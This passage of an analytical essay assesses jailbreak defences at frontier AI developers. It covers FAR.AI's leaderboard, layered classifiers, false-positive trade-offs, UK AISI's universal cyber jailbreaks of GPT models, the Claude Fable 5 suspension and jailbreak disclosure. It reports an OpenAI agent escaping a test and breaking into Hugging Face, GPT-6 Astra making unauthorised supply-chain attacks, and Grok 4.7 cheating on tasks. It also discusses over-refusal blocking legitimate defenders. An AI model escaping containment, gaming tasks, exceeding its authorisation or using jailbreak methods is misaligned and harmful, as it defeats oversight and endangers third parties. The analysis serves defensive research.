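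To check this, FAR.AI could compare the attacks it had previously reported to a developer with those it hadn't. It could also ask red-teamers who have never worked with any of the four companies to choose another 500 attacks. The evidence so far suggests that familiarity with FAR.AI's methods explains only part of the gap. Cisco tested older models from the same four companies with different attacks and found the same split, according to Help Net Security. Google had also received findings from FAR.AI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed anyway, though those findings came from a persuasion benchmark and would not have helped much with chemical weapons.

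If outside testing is a large part of why the two models passed, other developers can commission it too. But they can't get the same benefit by reading a paper, because each round of testing finds flaws in one particular system.

### Switching the layers off one at a time

In the missing experiment, a developer or a tester it trusts would run the same attacks on the same model with different layers switched on. For a model with an input classifier, an output classifier, a probe and a reasoning monitor, ten runs would cover the most useful cases: every layer on, every layer off, each layer missing in turn, and each layer alone. Ten runs of FAR.AI's first stage would take 600,000 attempts. FAR.AI seems to have paid nine cents or less per attempt on Grok. At that rate the runs would cost at most $54,000, though other models may be more expensive. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't switch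 off a company's safeguards.

Because the layers overlap, the experiment needs to test both removing each one from the full system and adding each one to the bare model. Suppose 200 of the 1,500 attacks are universal against Heron with no outer layers. Either the input classifier or the output classifier alone would cut this to 10, and the two together would cut it to zero. Removing the output classifier from the full system would then let only 10 attacks back in, but adding it to the bare model would stop 190. A competitor with no outer layers would be interested in the 190, while Heron's developer would use the 10 to decide whether the classifier is worth its running cost.

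The developer should also report average success rates. An attack whose success rate falls from 95% to 70% no longer counts as a universal jailbreak, but an attacker would still find it very useful.

Refusal training is harder to isolate because a developer can't switch it off in a finished model. The developer would need a second version of the model, trained the same way but without the refusal training. Some developers already have models trained to help without refusing, and Anthropic uses one to generate data for its classifiers.

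In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported an experiment close to this one in Anthropic's first classifier paper. They compared the same model with and without its classifiers, and found that the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past refusal training. This is the best direct evidence for FAR.AI's explanation, but it comes from a much older model and older classifiers, and it does not cover OpenAI's system.

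Cisco roughly halved the success of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by turning on reasoning and changing nothing else. It found no model card or public benchmark that reported this kind of variation. Reasoning isn't an outer layer, so the result shows that one setting can create a large gap without an added classifier. But it doesn't show that the model alone stopped the additional attacks. As Timm and colleagues point out, reasoning gives a model more chance to detect an attack and also gives a monitor more text to check.

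The case that layered defences explain the results is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Strong refusal training would explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results in chemistry, explosives and nuclear threats just as well as output monitors would. A developer that wanted to copy this success could not tell from this evidence whether to add monitors or retrain its model first.

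## Whether other developers can adopt them, and at what cost

A developer that can't tell which layer of a defence stopped the attacks can still copy every layer, if it has the time and money. FAR.AI thinks other developers can do this, and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. That is probably right about chemical, nuclear and explosive threats, where a few patient specialists could make a lot of progress. Cyber safeguards are more expensive because they get in the way of customers who provide much of the revenue. Computing power matters less than staffing or the effect on customers, since Anthropic's latest classifiers seem to add under 1% to the cost of running a model.

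### How long the work takes

Gleave estimates that a safeguard takes about a year of work, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that developers should start about a year before a production model needs it. This fits the leaders' experience, since by the July 2026 test Anthropic had been running its layered defences for 14 months and OpenAI for 12.

These figures measure how long the two companies had worked on their defences, not how long it takes to pass. Nobody ran the 1,500 attacks on their models in 2025, so OpenAI might have been able to pass after four months of work, or only shortly before it was tested. FAR.AI could narrow this down by running the same attacks on older Claude and GPT models that are still on sale.

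A company that follows Anthropic can skip some of the work, for example by avoiding the mistakes of Anthropic's first prototype, but it has to commission its own testing. Later repairs are much faster. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June, after a technique for extracting exploit code became known, and brought it back with a retrained classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

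Lack of time doesn't fully explain Grok's results. According to xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (August 2025), the company was adding safeguards against requests that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Nearly eleven months later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every domain but biology. It seems more likely that xAI did much less than a year's work outside biology than that a year was too short. The company has also said that it deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse, the two domains in which its system rejected many of FAR.AI's plain requests.

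Google has published more about its methods, but mainly about its probes, and it hasn't made clear which domains or products have them.

A year is also a long time in this field. F5 Labs cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If Google started on chemistry today and took a year, people could probably download something as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro well before Google finished. The benefit would therefore have to come from protecting later Gemini models. Much of the work should carry over, since a developer can reuse its written rules and training data but would have to refit any probes to the new model's activations.

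### Why chemistry and explosives lagged

Gleave's explanation is that these weapons were never a priority. It is also possible that the companies lack the training data, or that the line between harmful and legitimate requests is too blurred to train on. Either would be worse for the claim that publicly described defences are sufficient.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit, built its own test for a single report, which suggests that data isn't the main obstacle. For the technical half of the requests, Timm and colleagues defined 30 narrow topics, six in each domain, and had a jailbroken open-weight model propose 15 requests on each. Other models and the team's staff cut these 450 candidates to 180, which specialists from two outside companies then rated and suggested changes to. Training a classifier takes far more examples, including harmless ones that resemble the harmful ones, but Anthropic has published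 a way to generate both kinds from written rules.

Somebody still has to check the results. Gleave points out that a developer may need chemists for this and that many safety teams are small, so feasible work may never get done.

The blurred line makes chemistry and explosives difficult, but it is no excuse for jailbroken models answering openly harmful requests. I find Gleave's explanation the most convincing for these domains. It favours FAR.AI, because a company can change its priorities faster than it can solve a research problem.

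Jailbreaks in the cyber domain are harder to attribute to neglect. Gleave says that all the developers are now trying to secure this area, with the US government watching, and that testers still find major jailbreaks.

A company that neglects safeguards against chemical weapons misuse saves some salaries and hears few complaints, while any harm falls on other people. Governments can change these incentives. Anthropic lost 18 days of access to its best model because the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to restrict foreign nationals' use of Claude Fable 5. But this pressure fell on a developer with some of the strongest safeguards, because researchers at Amazon had reported on its model. With a shared test, the pressure would fall on developers of the models with the weakest safeguards instead.

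Private disclosure sometimes works without any order. FAR.AI gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts of their models' answers, so xAI and Google know exactly what went wrong. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that after FAR.AI reported its persuasion findings in 2025, newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to persuade people of harmful views less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. But the older models had complied with plain requests, so the fix didn't have to withstand attempts to get around it.

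### What the leaders could hand over

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Gleave why Anthropic couldn't simply give xAI the data it uses to train refusals. Gleave thinks this would cost little between companies in the same country, although rules on exporting weapons-related information could prevent it across borders. Training code is harder to pass on because it depends on each company's internal systems. He expects datasets, or even recipes for generating them, would already help a lot.

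Gleave would like the Frontier Model Forum to organise the exchange. According to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), developers have already committed to sharing measures against misuse. But a description of a measure is much less useful than the data behind it, and Gleave sees nobody with a strong incentive to share that data.

Publishing the data would be riskier in some domains than in others. Gleave is fairly comfortable with releasing cyber examples, because knowledge of which techniques are offensive is mostly public. In biology, an attacker who read an expert's list of questions that no model should answer would learn which experiments to look into.

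A recent FAR.AI workshop suggests how reluctant the companies are to share information. Someone proposed that developers notify one another before training a model whose reasoning humans can't read, without having to disclose how they would do it. Some people resisted even this because they worried about leaking intellectual property, and Gleave concluded that a third party would probably have to step in.

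One drawback of shared data is that if four companies train on the same examples, their classifiers may miss the same attacks, and a jailbreak for one model would be more likely to work on the rest. A company with hardly any chemical safeguards would still be better off using the shared data.

### Most of the people a safeguard stops are harmless

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate safeguard blocks more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary hosted model, receives 10 million requests, of which 100 (one in 100,000) are harmful, and that its safeguards catch 95 of those. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates (the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block).

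| | False-positive rate of 0.05% | False-positive rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate share of all blocked requests | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one | 53 | 526 |

In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the safeguards catch, and f the false-positive rate:

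legitimate share of blocked requests = f × (1 − h) / (f × (1 − h) + d × h)

Even if Heron caught all 100 harmful requests, the legitimate share at the lower rate would still be 98.0%. To bring the legitimate share down to 50%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about one in 105,000. That is about a fiftieth of 0.05%, which is roughly the rate Anthropic reports for its latest system.

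So Heron's developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent. At the lower rate, a blocked request has less than a 2% chance of being harmful. Banning people after one block would remove about fifty innocent users for each attacker. Even repeated blocks can mislead, because a toxicologist's ordinary work can set off the same filter every day.

Whether 5,000 mistaken blocks are too many depends on how much harm the 95 correct blocks prevented. If each mistake wastes a dollar's worth of a user's time, Heron's users lose about $53 worth of time for each harmful request stopped, or $526 at the higher rate. Either loss is small if the request would have helped someone release a pathogen, but even $53 is far too much to stop a request for a rude email.

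An average rate also doesn't show which users are blocked. If biology makes up 1% of Heron's traffic, or about 100,000 requests, and all the mistaken blocks fall there, an average rate of 0.05% would block 5% of legitimate biology questions, and a rate of 0.5% would block half. At the higher rate, the developer could truthfully report that 99.5% of harmless requests get through, even though a biology teacher would find the model nearly useless.

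### Wide margins in biology and in code

Claude Fable 5 seems to have a margin of this kind in biology, judging by Gleave's question about sake, though one user's anecdote can't show how often users run into it. Gleave still got an answer from a weaker Opus model, and a developer can make a wide margin bearable with a fallback like this. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model is also hard to jailbreak, and Claude Opus 4.8 did withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

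Biology probably brings in little of a general-purpose model's revenue, so a developer would lose little by annoying some of the people who ask about it. Blocking code requests could lose it more. Gleave says that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder in a computer, isn't that different from writing a driver, the ordinary software that lets an operating system control a device. If code that touches on security made up 10% of Heron's traffic, blocking half of it would affect 5% of all requests, ten times as many as blocking half of the biology questions. Many of those requests would come from companies that pay for coding agents.

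False alarms do even more harm when the model runs as an agent. A person who gets one refusal can rephrase the question, but an agent may call the model hundreds of times in a single job, and one block can halt the job. If a job takes 200 calls and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a mistaken block, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9995^200, or about 10%. At 0.5% per call, it is about 63%. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain kinds of work, so a company that builds shopping websites would see fewer interruptions than this, and one that tests networks for weaknesses would see more.

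Over-refusal has already hindered a defender in an emergency. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. F5 Labs reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. When its staff asked hosted frontier models to help analyse the malicious code, the models refused, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI had weakened the attacking agent's refusals for the test, so Hugging Face faced stricter safeguards than the agent that attacked it.

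FAR.AI had a milder form of the same problem. It wanted AI models to rate how harmful its draft requests were, but proprietary models often refused, so it used open-weight ones instead. Gleave says that over-refusal is holding back the deployment of safeguards, and that academics who want to study over-refusal have lacked good collections of requests that a model should not refuse.

Cyber safeguards can still be practical for a company that sells coding agents, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sell them and both passed FAR.AI's test in cyber. But neither that test nor any published refusal rate for cyber shows how many legitimate programmers the safeguards interrupt, so a competitor can't tell how much matching them would disrupt its own users.

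### Letting trusted users through

The usual remedy is a trusted-access programme, in which a developer verifies a customer's identity and relaxes some safeguards for them. Gleave expects companies to block requests broadly on subjects that earn them little, and to rely on such programmes for the few people who need more access. For example, a verified researcher studying antibiotic resistance could get full answers that an anonymous account could not. The developer can still block the most dangerous requests for everyone.

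Trusted access works better when fewer customers account for most of the legitimate requests. Suppose 400 hospitals and laboratories send 80% of the 5,000 harmless biology questions that Heron blocks. Vetting those 400 would reduce the mistaken blocks to 1,000. If the 5,000 blocked requests are about code instead, they may come from several thousand companies, freelancers and students, and vetting the 400 largest customers might prevent only a fifth of the mistaken blocks. Trusted access therefore helps least in cyber, where mistaken blocks do the most harm.

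A company under attack needs help within hours, so a check that takes two weeks is no use unless the company applied beforehand. Large security firms will have done so, but a small hospital probably won't have.

Developers often know little about who is using their models. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to F5 Labs. Labenz suggested spending more computing power on doubtful cases by having a second frontier model examine a flagged request together with the account's history. That would help when the history belongs to one person, but less when a service such as OpenRouter passes on requests from many customers and the developer may not know who sent each one.

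Attackers also have a reason to steal trusted accounts, because they may not need a jailbreak once they control one. The developer can reduce this risk by continuing to monitor trusted accounts and limiting each to its stated purpose, so that nobody can use a hospital's account to get malware. Gleave accepts that allowing dual-use requests will lead to some abuse, but he thinks refusing them all would be a mistake.

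### Models released since July

The most direct way to test whether other developers can catch up is to run FAR.AI's attacks on newer Grok and Gemini models. FAR.AI has promised to keep its leaderboard current, and the first stage of the test would cost at most about $5,400 per model, based on the price FAR.AI seems to have paid for Grok 4.5. Other testers' results for newer models are mixed, and they measure different things.

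xAI's Grok models rose 48 points in F5 Labs' index, from last place for Grok 4.5 in August to third for Grok 4.7 High in a later ranking. That ranking has no date, but it includes Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't be older than late September. Grok 4.3's score had already risen by 54 points in a month with no change of version number. The scores don't show how much of either rise came from better defences, because F5 Labs adds new attacks to its set, as it did in July, and xAI may have changed the safeguards on a model already on sale. The "High" in the newer entry presumably refers to a reasoning setting, which can itself make a model harder to attack.

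The index also measures something broader than FAR.AI's test. F5 Labs says it measures how easily common jailbreaks and prompt injections get a model to produce harmful or policy-violating output. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as a web page. A model could become much better at resisting these attacks and still have a universal jailbreak for explosives. Grok 4.7's score is a good reason to test it again, but it doesn't show that xAI has closed the gaps.

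Gray Swan's tracker also covers newer models. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection better than any other model, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google can evidently make a model very resistant to some kinds of manipulation. But a prompt injection usually targets the model's user, and a developer can defend against it by training the model to ignore commands in web pages. That training doesn't stop a user from getting a harmful answer they want.

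Grok 4.7 did badly on another of the tracker's measures, cheating 50.9% of the time to get a high score without completing the task. This has little to do with jailbreaks either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* notes that Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and funds its public assessments itself. Scores for individual models on those tests would be much better evidence of whether xAI and Google have caught up.

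0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* still lists Grok as the most jailbroken model family and Google's Flash as the second. But the ranking covers six months, so it mixes older and newer releases, and it draws on only 40 scans of 26 models.

The best evidence of progress comes from biology. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested whether models could recognise hazards hidden in seemingly ordinary research. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (1 September 2026) reports that Grok 4.6 was the best of the models tested at refusing such tasks while still completing routine work. xAI has an interest in publicising this result, but LatchBio did the analysis. LatchBio also found that the safeguards did not lower Grok's scores on other biology benchmarks, so stronger refusals need not make a model less useful.

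Biology was already the only domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so this result doesn't address the gaps in the other four. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, whereas the other models it tested relied overwhelmingly on outside moderation. In FAR.AI's test, by contrast, xAI's system had stopped most plain biology requests before Grok 4.5 could answer. xAI may have changed its approach between the two versions, or its filter may catch plain requests and miss disguised ones. If a later Grok passes FAR.AI's test mainly through refusal training, xAI will have reached the floor without most of the outer layers that FAR.AI recommends.

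## Jailbreaks found in the models that passed

Skilled testers have broken models that passed FAR.AI's test, so a version of Grok or Gemini that passed could be broken too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and researchers at Amazon got past one of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards within days of its release. These results don't contradict FAR.AI, whose Minimal Standard leaves out adaptive attacks, but they do count against reading the sufficiency claim as a promise that published defences will keep out a skilled attacker.

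### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The Institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch. OpenAI reports in the system card that the testers needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but it had set up the Institute's copy incorrectly, so the Institute couldn't check whether the final version worked.

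FAR.AI's 1,500 static attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5. This result and the Institute's concern slightly different systems, because OpenAI changed the safeguards after the Institute's test. Even so, they suggest that finding no jailbreaks in a static test reveals little about what a skilled attacker could do. If an expert charges $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for the models that passed. This comparison doesn't count the years it takes to develop that skill.

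GPT-5.6 Sol did no better against the same testers. The Institute worked in rounds, reporting jailbreaks for OpenAI to fix and then trying again. OpenAI says the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and that some of them let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

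The testers had help that a criminal wouldn't have. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of its monitor, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Such access can make an attack much faster. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Real attackers get some feedback, since they can learn something from the way a request fails, but less than the testers had. The difference in access may be why the Institute needed hours while Gleave's team needs weeks.

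OpenAI's own search was far larger but found less. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks, and after further fixes it completed none.

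Long tasks are hard for an attacker because the safeguards can block the attack at any step. An attack that gets past them on 99% of steps will complete a 200-step task only about 13% of the time (0.99^200), if the steps are independent. To succeed about 80% of the time, it would have to get past them on 99.9% of steps. This is why OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks. Some of the Institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, so they must have been extremely reliable, or their failures were concentrated in a few tasks.

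OpenAI's defences also seem weaker on cyber than on biology. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology content and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber content.

UK AISI has since warned of a different problem in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain (the outside code that other programs depend on) without authorisation, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. This isn't a jailbreak, because no user is trying to get past a safeguard, so a filter for malicious requests might not catch it.

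### The alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Most of the public detail about the flaw comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in making it look minor.

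According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this took. It found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these findings are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

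In explaining the incident, Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made this safety margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets a request within the margin through, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

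A wide margin makes small failures less dangerous, but Anthropic decides how wide the margin is and which jailbreaks fall within it, so outsiders need some independent check. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provided one by reviewing the safeguards before the government lifted its export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

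Anthropic fixed this by training a new classifier on the reported behaviour, and restored access on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% applies only to that technique and is a rate per attempt. Someone who tried 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the protection also depends on Anthropic noticing people who keep trying.

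The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic later loosened the restrictions with Claude Fable 5.1, which people may use to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. It reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because of this change. So within about three months of the suspension, Anthropic was allowing much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

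The government's action implies a much stricter meaning of "sufficient" than FAR.AI's, because the government acted on what Anthropic describes as one narrow jailbreak, while FAR.AI counts only universal ones. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. If "sufficient" means that nobody can ever get past a safeguard, then no published defence is sufficient, and neither are the defences of any model that passed.

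Claude Fable 5 has the better record on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government and outside groups including the Institute attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still had none to report on 30 June, although it expects someone to find one eventually. The Institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards in every round. Both models scored zero on FAR.AI's test, so it couldn't have revealed this difference. The testers may not have had the same access to both models, and a wide margin would make Claude Fable 5 harder to break in cyber simply because it answers fewer questions there.

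FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Anthropic restored the model, so it presumably tested the version with the new classifier. The classifier probably wasn't why the model passed, since Claude Opus 4.8 also passed.

### Do jailbroken answers get worse?

A jailbreak does less harm if it also makes the model less competent. Early work from ETH Zurich suggested that this "jailbreak tax" could be very large, so a developer might hope that anyone who got past its safeguards would be left with a much less capable model.

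Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and applied each to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mainly in biology. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, since a real attacker would try to get the most out of the model. They measured the tax as:

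loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

Jailbreaking reduced benchmark accuracy by a relative average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 (20.4 percentage points), but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting (7.1 points). At that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on all five benchmarks. An attacker may therefore get more from jailbreaking a strong model than from using a weaker one that never refuses.

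The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to work out what the question was. On one benchmark, models' decoding success correlated closely with their success on the questions (r = 0.793). The jailbreak tax therefore protects the most capable models least, though these are the models developers would most want to protect.

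Losses varied widely around the averages. For Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the loss ranged from almost nothing to about 25%, depending on the benchmark. Across all the models, losses were larger on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on questions that mostly tested recall, at 21.8% on the most demanding benchmark and 12.0% on the least.

Multiple-choice questions also understate the damage, because a model can still guess some answers correctly, while an attacker who needs a complete procedure can't rely on lucky guesses. Suppose a model's score on four-option questions falls from 85% to 70%, a measured loss of about 18%. If the model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, it could work out 80% of the answers before and 60% after, a loss of 25%.

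The evidence on whether jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on longer tasks is mixed. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied some of their jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training and found an average performance loss of 40% on an agentic task. But when OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. These results are compatible because the first is an average over several jailbreaks, while the second comes from a single jailbreak chosen for its strength, as a real attacker would choose one.

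Automated adaptive attacks have defeated deployed classifiers, and Zhu and colleagues found that the resulting answers lost almost none of their quality.

They recommend that no safety case for a frontier model should rely on jailbreaks making its answers less accurate. All of them work at Anthropic, and the finding is awkward for the company, which makes it more credible. They tested only Claude models, but if Grok and Gemini behave similarly, the jailbroken answers that FAR.AI collected were probably about as accurate as those models' ordinary answers. That would partly make up for the graders not checking whether the jailbroken answers were correct.

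### Does the defender have the advantage?

Gleave spent about a decade arguing that attackers would beat defenders. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he now thinks defenders with the right technology have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns.

His reason is that this kind of misuse demands a lot from the attack. In the classic image-recognition experiments, an attacker adds invisible noise to an image and succeeds if the program mislabels one object. An attacker who wants help building a weapon needs the model to understand the request and keep complying for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. The attacker also has to get past several different defences repeatedly. OpenAI's CyberGym result supports this, since even an enormous search produced an attack that mostly failed over long tasks.

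Gleave describes breaking the leading models as difficult but doable for a persistent expert with resources. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had jailbroken every system it tested, even though the time required had risen as much as 40-fold between two of them. The defender's advantage here means that the resources needed for an attack grow faster than those needed for defence, and a determined attacker may still have enough.

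Critics can reply that the most dangerous attackers are the ones who can put in the effort. A student who gives up after two evenings was never likely to shut down a power grid. OpenAI's own threat model for cyber supports this. It lists mid-tier nation states, cyber terrorists and organised criminals among the groups that lack the skills or resources for the worst attacks and might get them from a model. A mid-tier state can certainly put six hours of expert work into a jailbreak, and probably several weeks.

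The objection also has a theoretical version. CybersecAsia reports that Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, has presented a formal argument that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adaptive attack. He recommends continuous testing and updating instead of a search for perfect prevention. His argument establishes at most that a successful attack always exists. It doesn't establish whether finding one costs $50 or $50 million, and FAR.AI's disagreement with its critics is almost entirely about that cost.

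Evidence from actual misuse suggests that easy attacks matter too. Gleave cites Cambridge University research which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram uses language models to troubleshoot explosives and trains its members in jailbreaking. The group turned to AI partly because it lacks experts. According to AI Frontiers, some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Nothing suggests that the group could sustain weeks of expert work against a leading model, so a minimum standard of defence that rules out easy attacks might well stop it.

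The strongest states, at the other extreme, have their own weapons scientists and hackers, so they would gain less from a jailbreak. The hardest cases are groups in between that can afford a few good red-teamers but not a weapons programme. The published defences make jailbreaks more expensive for these groups, but no public evidence shows that the added expense is enough to stop them.

Gleave is more pessimistic about dual-use requests, where he expects some abuse to get through. In cyber, he hopes defenders can use AI to rewrite software in safer forms and install fixes within days, though he has heard that some hospitals take more than a year to update their operating systems. In biology, where nobody can patch the human body against a new virus the way they can patch software, he expects safeguards mainly to give people time to prepare in other ways.

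### Fixing jailbreaks after someone finds them

If no model can resist every attack, a developer has to find successful attacks quickly and block them. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its most important reporting channels around the clock, and OpenAI has a rapid response team.

Developers usually take longer to discover a jailbreak than to fix it. Suppose a criminal finds a universal jailbreak for Heron, the imaginary hosted model, and uses it sparingly. If the developer takes 40 days to notice and three days to train a new classifier, the criminal can use the jailbreak for 43 days. Cutting the repair to one day would reduce that to 41. If the repair still took three days but an independent researcher found the jailbreak on the fifth day and reported it at once, the criminal would have eight days.

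How much an attacker gains from those days depends on the domain. A criminal running an intrusion needs Heron's help throughout, and loses that help when the developer blocks the jailbreak. Someone who used the first day to copy instructions for making a toxin still has them after the block, though they may need Heron's help again when something goes wrong in the laboratory. Patching therefore protects better against cyberattacks than against chemical or biological weapons.

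A developer also has to keep records to find attacks that nobody reports. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 so that it could study and fix jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy caused real difficulties with customers. For Claude Fable 5.1, it plans to store the data in infrastructure that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the model with no data retention, which will presumably make unreported attacks from those accounts harder to detect.

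Patching works best when there are few jailbreaks to find. If Heron has ten thousand, fixing a hundred of them hardly matters. The Institute's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that there are many cyber jailbreaks, because each round of fixes left new ones to find. A good fix can block a whole family of attacks, though, so the number of families matters more than the number of individual prompts.

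Outsiders could estimate the supply by comparing reports, in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. If one team finds 20 jailbreaks, another finds 15, and five are the same, the estimate is:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Both teams will tend to find the easy jailbreaks, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. But if the overlap grew from month to month, that would be good evidence that patching was leaving fewer jailbreaks to find. No one can compare the reports at present, because they go to different companies under confidentiality agreements.

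### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that the reporting system is broken. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but researchers must apply and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings without permission. The agreements can apply even after the developer has fixed the flaw, and it is unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

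Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers about it, but the programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because the government had pressured it on cyber, and they want the same arrangement for other domains.

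The two developers whose models failed FAR.AI's test have the weakest channels for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nine months later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for chemistry in xAI's Grok 4.5. These findings may be unrelated, but a company that doesn't answer such an email is probably missing other reports.

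Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. It points users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method and come with no promise of a response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason, noting that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic also fixed a narrow flaw in Claude Fable 5 in under three weeks, which counts against Google's reason, at least for flaws of that kind.

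For the sufficiency claim, this is one of the clearest gaps that xAI and Google could close with known methods. A monitored inbox and a written policy require no research, and two competitors already have more elaborate versions. Both companies would still need people to read the reports and train the fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes:

- confidentiality agreements that let researchers describe their work in outline after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected companies
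- a published scale for judging severity, ideally with an independent appeal
- channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm
- regular sharing of jailbreak data and fixes between companies

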